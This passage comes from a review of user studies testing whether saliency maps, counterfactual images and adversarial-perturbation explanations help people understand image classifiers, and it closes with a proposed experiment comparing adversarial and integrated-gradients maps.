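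A third of the images in the pool had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors and a third had errors caused by PGD attacks. These are the average shares of correct decisions:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

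On ImageNet, no map differed significantly from the others, and people did significantly better with the training images than with Grad-CAM. On the dogs, Extremal Perturbation and the training images made people significantly less accurate. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than any group was on the dogs.

The maps look more useful when the unattacked ImageNet images are reweighted to their natural proportions. An automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the network's confidence reached 0.55 was right 80.79 percent of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.79 percent, and people who also had a map reached up to 88.77 percent. But the map of the most prominent object also improved on the automatic rule, so the gain doesn't show that people learned anything about the classifier. They may simply have looked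 at the object more carefully.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of network with built-in explanations. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM on bird species, they believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions, but also 67.2 percent of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

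In a harder task, people saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same image, one for each of four classes, without the class names. They had to pick the map for the correct class and the map for the class the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Images | Picked the correct class | Picked the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, network correct | 71.2% | 69.2% |
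| Birds, network wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, network correct | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, network wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

The second row is the most informative. When the network misidentified a bird, people could often tell which class it had predicted, but they had almost no idea which class was right. The maps contained information about the output but didn't show that it was wrong. The comparison with guessing is weak, though, because without class names people had only the maps to go on, and any visible difference between the maps could raise the score.

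### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of how people use a map to guess a network's answer. They propose that people first assume the network will answer as they would themselves. They then compare its map with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and move towards the answer whose imagined map is more similar. In symbols,

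$$P(c \mid e, x) \;\propto\; P(c \mid x)\, \exp\big(\lambda\, \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c)\big)$$

Here P(c | x) is how likely people think class c is before they see the map e, and e_c is the map they would draw for that class. The similarity is 1 for maps of identical shape and 0 for maps with no overlap. λ sets how strongly the similarity counts.

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and people give "quill" a probability of 27 percent before seeing the network's saliency map. The map has a similarity of 0.7 to the region they would outline for the quill and 0.3 to the region they would outline for the toaster. With a λ of 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 73 percent.

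To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 images, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Some participants outlined the regions they considered important for each of two classes. Others, 41 without maps and 46 with them, guessed which of the two classes the network had chosen. Without maps, people picked the true class 73 percent of the time, as the theory predicts for people who expect the network to be right. Maps raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it slightly when the network was right.

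The theory's predictions for individual images had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. This correlation overstates the theory's accuracy, because its starting probabilities came from people who had judged the same images without maps. Still, the predictions were significantly worse when the comparison of maps was left out. The maps came from a method called Bayesian Teaching, so the sizes of these effects may differ for Grad-CAM or IG.

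The formula also suggests why maps failed on the foxes. Someone who would outline the same ears for both species finds the network's map equally similar to both drawings, so the map leaves the odds unchanged. The formula implies that a map can persuade people without being faithful, because a map that resembles what they would have drawn will strengthen their belief whether or not the network used the highlighted region.

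### Trust and preference

People like having explanations even when they use them badly. In *HIVE*, averaged over all the methods, participants would choose a network without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one. They rated their understanding of the explanations between "fair" and "good", but lowered the rating after learning their scores.

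In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient saliency maps from one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks. They judged whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can show which network's maps people find more convincing, but not whether their trust is deserved.

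Two other studies set tasks with a correct answer, but these tasks were easier than predicting the network's output on a new image. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and chose the class the model was focusing on. This tests whether people can read the map. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which compared Grad-CAM with three methods related to SHAP, 43 people saw a map and a partly hidden image and tried to name the object. A map scores well on this task if it leaves a recognisable part of the object visible, so a faithful map of the husky network would score badly because it would reveal mostly snow.

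### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues found that deletion, insertion and mu-Fidelity scores were all poor predictors of how useful their six kinds of map were. Deletion scores had a weak and possibly inverse relationship with usefulness, and some of the maps that scored best on deletion were among the least useful. A map's simplicity, measured by how well its image file compressed, predicted usefulness well for the huskies and wolves but not for the leaves.

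A saliency map's agreement with human-drawn boxes is little better at predicting people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues correlated three measures of this agreement, including the pointing game, with people's accuracy on 150 correctly classified images per dataset. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how well Grad-CAM located the object and how confident people were in the prediction.

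One reason for the mismatch is that a deletion score doesn't depend on whether people can read the map. IG had the best deletion scores among the established methods in Zhang and McMillan's tests on convolutional networks, but Nguyen and colleagues rejected its maps as too noisy in a pilot study. Another reason is that a map's usefulness depends on the task, which doesn't affect its deletion score. For example, even a perfectly faithful map of the fox network might highlight the ears for both species.

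The evidence is too limited to conclude that faithfulness makes maps less useful. Six methods on three datasets give only 18 data points, and six of those come from the fox dataset, where no method helped. Deletion is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so a map that scores well on deletion but helps people little may be unfaithful.

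## Human tests of perturbation-based explanations

Many methods produce counterfactual explanations, but few studies have tested whether these explanations help people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on such explanations evaluated them with users. The evidence on adversarial perturbations is mostly indirect. Elliott and colleagues tested their maps without human participants, and Woods and colleagues called for a study with human operators. The closest experiments with people used keywords in text, masks, regions swapped between photographs, and realistic altered images.

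### Keywords from an attack

Hsieh and colleagues support Greedy-AS, their method of ranking pixels by how easily an attack succeeds on them, partly with a user study that used text instead of images. Thirty people with a computer science background read sentences labeled with their correct topics and marked the five to seven words in each that they considered most relevant to its topic. For each of 30 sentences, Hsieh and colleagues treated the words marked most often as the right answer and measured how well each method's top five words matched them.

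On a scale from 0 to 1, Greedy-AS scored 0.76, Expected Gradients 0.73, gradient saliency 0.71, IG 0.61 and a random choice 0.25. Greedy-AS, gradient saliency and IG each matched the top word in 83 percent of sentences, but IG fell behind on the lower-ranked words. The paper's text lists IG as one of the two best methods for the top word, but its table shows Expected Gradients in that place, with 90 percent.

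None of the 30 people saw an explanation, so the study can't show that Greedy-AS helps anyone. It measures agreement with human judgment, as the pointing game does for images. Hsieh and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence of faithfulness, provided that people can identify the words responsible for the classifier's prediction. But the participants marked words that fit the correct topic, and the classifier may have relied on other words.

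Attacks can also produce explanations in words. In *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2020) attacked photographs of birds and compared the attributes that a model predicted before and after. When the model misclassified a cardinal as a "pine grosbeak", "crested head" and "red beak" changed to "plain head" and "black beak". They call such explanations intuitive and human-understandable but report no test with people. Readers might find the explanations confusing because the attack doesn't visibly change the bird, so "black beak" would appear next to a photograph of a red one. When they tried to locate the new attributes in the attacked photographs, some matched no part of the picture and others were matched to the wrong place.

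### Optimised masks and swapped regions

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tested I-GOS against Grad-CAM and their own structured attention graphs. I-GOS searches for the best mask much as Meaningful Perturbation does, but uses integrated gradients to guide the search. A structured attention graph starts from a few small regions, each enough for the network to give at least 90 percent of its original score, and shows how the score falls as patches are removed.

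Sixty engineering students, split into three groups, answered ten questions about a VGG network. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden, and the students chose the copy they thought the network would score higher for the original class. Guessing would give five correct answers on average. Students shown graphs averaged 8.6, those shown I-GOS masks 5.4 and those shown Grad-CAM maps 5.3. With about 20 people per group, neither the I-GOS nor the Grad-CAM average is clearly better than guessing. Students who saw masks or maps were about as confident when wrong as when right.

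The task suited the graphs because, in many cases, students could probably look up something close to the answer. The graphs display the network's actual scores for partly hidden versions of the same photograph, and students could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs and scored significantly lower, although graphs without the click feature still led to higher scores than both kinds of map.

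A single map also leaves out alternatives. Shitole and colleagues found an average of almost two non-overlapping regions per photograph that were each sufficient for the classification. People who see a map highlighting only one of these regions can't tell from it what happens when that region is hidden and the other is visible. A map from a single PGD run has the same problem. Optimised masks had no clear advantage over Grad-CAM in the error-spotting study by Nguyen and colleagues.

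Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took photographs of two bird species and searched for the region of one that, when copied into the other, did most to change the network's answer. The swap takes place in the network's feature maps, so people see two photographs with the matching regions highlighted. In the experiment, 26 graduate students of machine learning learned to tell pairs of species apart. Each session had nine training photographs and five test photographs, and students who answered wrongly during training received one of three kinds of feedback:

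| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" only | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM map | 74.29% |
| Highlighted region swap | 78.77% |

The region swaps ranked first, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Goyal and colleagues report 87 percent confidence that the swaps beat plain feedback and 51 percent confidence that they beat Grad-CAM, both below the usual requirement of 95 percent. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the design needed more than 100 participants. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4 percent with swaps and 61.7 percent without explanations.

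The test measured what students had learned about birds. Highlighting a beak can teach students to look at beaks even if the network relied on something else, so a better result would not have shown that they understood the network. The swap feedback also included a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, which may have helped even without highlighting.

Delaney and colleagues describe another comparison, by Akula and colleagues, that included Grad-CAM, LIME, region swaps and the contrastive explanation method (CEM). CEM is close to an adversarial attack because it searches for a sparse change to the pixels that alters the class, but it also keeps the altered image similar to the training data. Akula and colleagues' own method, CoCoX, came first on agreement with the network's predictions and on satisfaction, and CEM and region swaps ranked next. These results are weak evidence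 for perturbation-based explanations because the groups were small. The experiment with experts divided 20 people among ten groups, and each person judged only five test images, while the experiment with non-experts had six people per group. Delaney and colleagues add that the training asked people to name a counterfactual class, which probably put the ordinary saliency maps at a disadvantage.

### Altered X-rays

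Counterfactual images have done better in comparisons with saliency maps. In the studies below, these images come from generative models, which make visible, realistic changes, unlike ordinary adversarial attacks. The results therefore apply only partly to adversarial perturbations.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained a generator to turn chest X-rays that a classifier labelled healthy into ones it labelled pneumonia, and the reverse. They showed 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in health care, either these altered images or maps from LIME or LRP. For each of 12 X-rays, participants moved a slider that gradually blended the original into the explanation, and then predicted the classifier's label. After each prediction, they were shown the label. The classifier had mislabelled half of the X-rays.

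People shown altered images predicted the classifier's answers better than the other groups did, by about one and a half standard deviations, and were more satisfied with their explanations. People shown LIME maps trusted the classifier about as much, although they predicted its answers far less accurately.

The prediction task probably exaggerates the benefit, because people saw an explanation of the same X-ray they were judging. A counterfactual image always moves away from the classifier's current label, so if the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have labelled the X-ray "healthy". Anyone who noticed this could answer correctly without knowing how the classifier worked. The LIME and LRP maps did not reveal the label in this way, partly because Mertes and colleagues had removed the negative scores, which had confused people in a pilot study.

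Mertes and colleagues also asked people to describe what the classifier relied on. People shown altered images were more likely to mention the cloudiness of the lungs, while people shown maps often named other organs or areas around the lungs. These descriptions are better evidence of understanding, because people couldn't get the answer from the slider. Still, people may have learned what pneumonia looks like and assumed that the classifier used the same signs.

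A generator trained without the classifier would make a good control. Mertes and colleagues built one for a separate test, and its images changed the classifier's prediction for only 37.75 percent of X-rays, compared with 94.68 percent for the full method. If people learned as much from its images as from the full method's, the benefit would come from seeing realistic examples of sick and healthy lungs rather than from an explanation of this classifier.

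They expect the method to help most when a decision depends on texture, since a saliency map can show where the lungs are but not how cloudy they look to the classifier. Their images change the X-ray far more than needed to alter the decision, which made the differences easy for lay people to see, but specialists might find them exaggerated.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, come closest to a comparison with IG on the same network and images. Their method compresses an X-ray into a short code, shifts the code step by step along the gradient of the classifier's score, and decodes the shifted codes into the frames of an animation. They call this the "exact opposite" of an adversarial attack because the decoder prevents invisible changes to scattered pixels. But the method still follows the classifier's gradient, as an attack does, though it changes the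 code instead of the pixels. As with ACE's diffusion filter, the animation can't show a feature that the decoder can't reproduce.

Two radiologists viewed 240 X-rays twice, once with gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients maps side by side, and once with the animation and a still map made from it. The classifier had predicted a disease for every X-ray, and half of these predictions were wrong. The radiologists rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

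With the animation, confidence in correct answers rose by 0.15 (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong answers also rose by 0.04, but this change was not significant (p = 0.57). The difference between these changes, 0.11, measures whether the radiologists became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its standard error, calculated from the published spreads, is about 0.09, so the study doesn't establish an improvement. Cohen and colleagues raise overconfidence as a concern.

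The radiologists found the animation more intuitive, and one of them suspected that the classifier was using the chest tube to detect collapsed lungs. Finding such a shortcut would be useful, but this is only one person's impression. The test had only two readers, so it can't show how other radiologists would respond, and one reader's initials match those of a co-author. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) appears to describe the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

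Cohen and colleagues also found that overlap with expert-drawn disease outlines was a poor guide to the animation's quality. Longer codes improved the overlap score, but the images then changed in spots that seemed unrelated to the disease.

Other medical studies have done less testing with people, or none so far. In *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022), radiologists assessed the clinical relevance of altered X-rays. Medically relevant changes are easier to interpret, but specialists can't tell by looking at them whether the classifier relies on them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calculates altered images from the classifier alone, so there is no separate generator that might add changes of its own. It leaves testing whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

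### Finding a planted bias

In the X-ray studies, nobody knew exactly what the classifier relied on. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs. Sixt and colleagues also linked colour and block shape to the species, but not background colour or posture.

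After training the network, they changed one attribute at a time to measure how much each mattered. Changing the legs reversed 41.7 percent of the answers, compared with 7.1 percent for colour, 3.9 percent for block shape and 2.6 percent for the background. The background's effects had no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

This network can convert its internal features back into an image exactly, and its final decision is a linear function of those features. Sixt and colleagues made counterfactual images by moving the features along that function's weight vector, which is also the direction of the smallest l2 perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision. Their method is therefore close to an adversarial perturbation, but it perturbs the features instead of the pixels, and no separate generator filters the result.

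The study recruited 240 people online and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw rows of counterfactual images, and another saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. A third group saw "concepts", sets of example images with highlighted regions that correspond to patterns inside the network. Everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

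| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactual images | Plain grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, people did not do significantly better with the counterfactual images than with the plain grid (p = 0.441). The images helped people find the leg and colour effects but led more of them to believe that the background mattered. They changed the background slightly, about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. An adversarial perturbation may be more likely to mislead people in this way, because it usually changes pixels all over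 the picture.

The plain grid is a demanding control that most of the other studies lack. It measures how much people can learn from the network's outputs alone, which here was nearly as much as they learned from the explanations.

The study had no saliency-map group, so it can't show whether counterfactual images are better than maps. The concept group's results suggest a difficulty that maps might share. If an explanation highlights the whole animal, people can't tell whether its colour, shape or posture mattered, and several participants said this kind of overlap confused them. An adversarial map that shows only the size of each pixel's change has the same limitation as an IG map.

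### How people would alter the image

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the counterfactual images themselves. They gave 42 students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, along with the correct label and the network's answer. The students edited each digit to help the network get it right. Half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes. Five other people did the same with 30 misclassified doodles, without that instruction.

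Delaney and colleagues compared people's edits with the output of four algorithms. One of these, Min-Edit, searches for a small change in pixel values that brings the network to the target class, so it is effectively an adversarial attack. On the digits, people changed the images much more than Min-Edit and two of the other algorithms did. When told to change as little as possible, people made smaller edits, but these were still larger than the algorithms' edits. People's edited images also looked more like typical members of the correct class. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

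Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations that resemble typical examples. The experiment doesn't test this, because nobody saw or rated the algorithms' images. The students also couldn't know where the network's decision boundary lay, so the safest way to help the network was to draw an unmistakable digit. Delaney and colleagues then averaged all the human responses to each image before comparing them with the algorithms' output. This averaging evens out individual quirks and could make the result look more typical. The study shows that people and attacks change images differently, but drawings made without access to the network can't show what it depends on.

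An experiment by Cai and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues also describe, measured the reactions of 1,150 participants whose doodles a classifier tried to recognise. When the classifier failed, seeing other drawings of the intended object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing similar drawings from other classes, a form of counterfactual explanation, did not. The drawings shown were real ones rather than altered copies of the participant's own, so the result is only weak evidence about small edits.

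### A direct test against integrated gradients

These studies don't show whether people would learn more from an adversarial map than from an IG map. An experiment could test this with one ordinary network and pictures like those of Sixt and colleagues, because researchers can measure what a network relies on in such pictures. Some of the relevant attributes should be in different parts of the picture, so that a map can separate them. At least one should be in a dark area, which IG can't mark when its reference image is black.

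Each participant would study the same pictures and network answers, with one of five displays:

| Display | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No map | Shows what people learn from the network's answers alone |
| IG map | The established method |
| Adversarial map, averaged over several attacks | The method under test |
| Map of fine detail, made without the network | Shows whether any map helps by making people look more closely |
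| Map of the attributes known to matter | Shows how much a correct map could help |

The IG and adversarial maps should be equally blurred and highlight the same share of pixels, because blur alone considerably changed the scores of Elliott and colleagues' maps. The researchers should also fix the attack's norm, pixel range and penalty, as well as IG's reference image, before the experiment, using images that don't appear in it.

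Participants would then predict the network's answers for new pictures without seeing any maps, so that the maps couldn't give away the answers as the explanations did in the X-ray study by Mertes and colleagues. The network should misclassify half of these pictures, as in the animal tasks of Colin and colleagues. Afterwards, participants would judge which attributes the network uses. If they did well with the map of known attributes but badly with the IG and adversarial maps, the problem would probably be what those two maps highlight. If even the map of known attributes didn't help, a more faithful attribution method would be unlikely to help either.

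In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps improved predictions by about half a standard deviation compared with no maps. The experiment would need about 64 usable participants per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large between two groups. Sixt and colleagues excluded a fifth of their completed responses, so recruiting 80 per group would be sensible. They estimated that repeating their two experiments, with 290 people, would cost around £2,500. At that rate, 400 people would cost about £3,500. The difference between two kinds of map may well be smaller than the difference between a map and none. If it were half as large, the IG and adversarial groups would need about 250 usable participants each.
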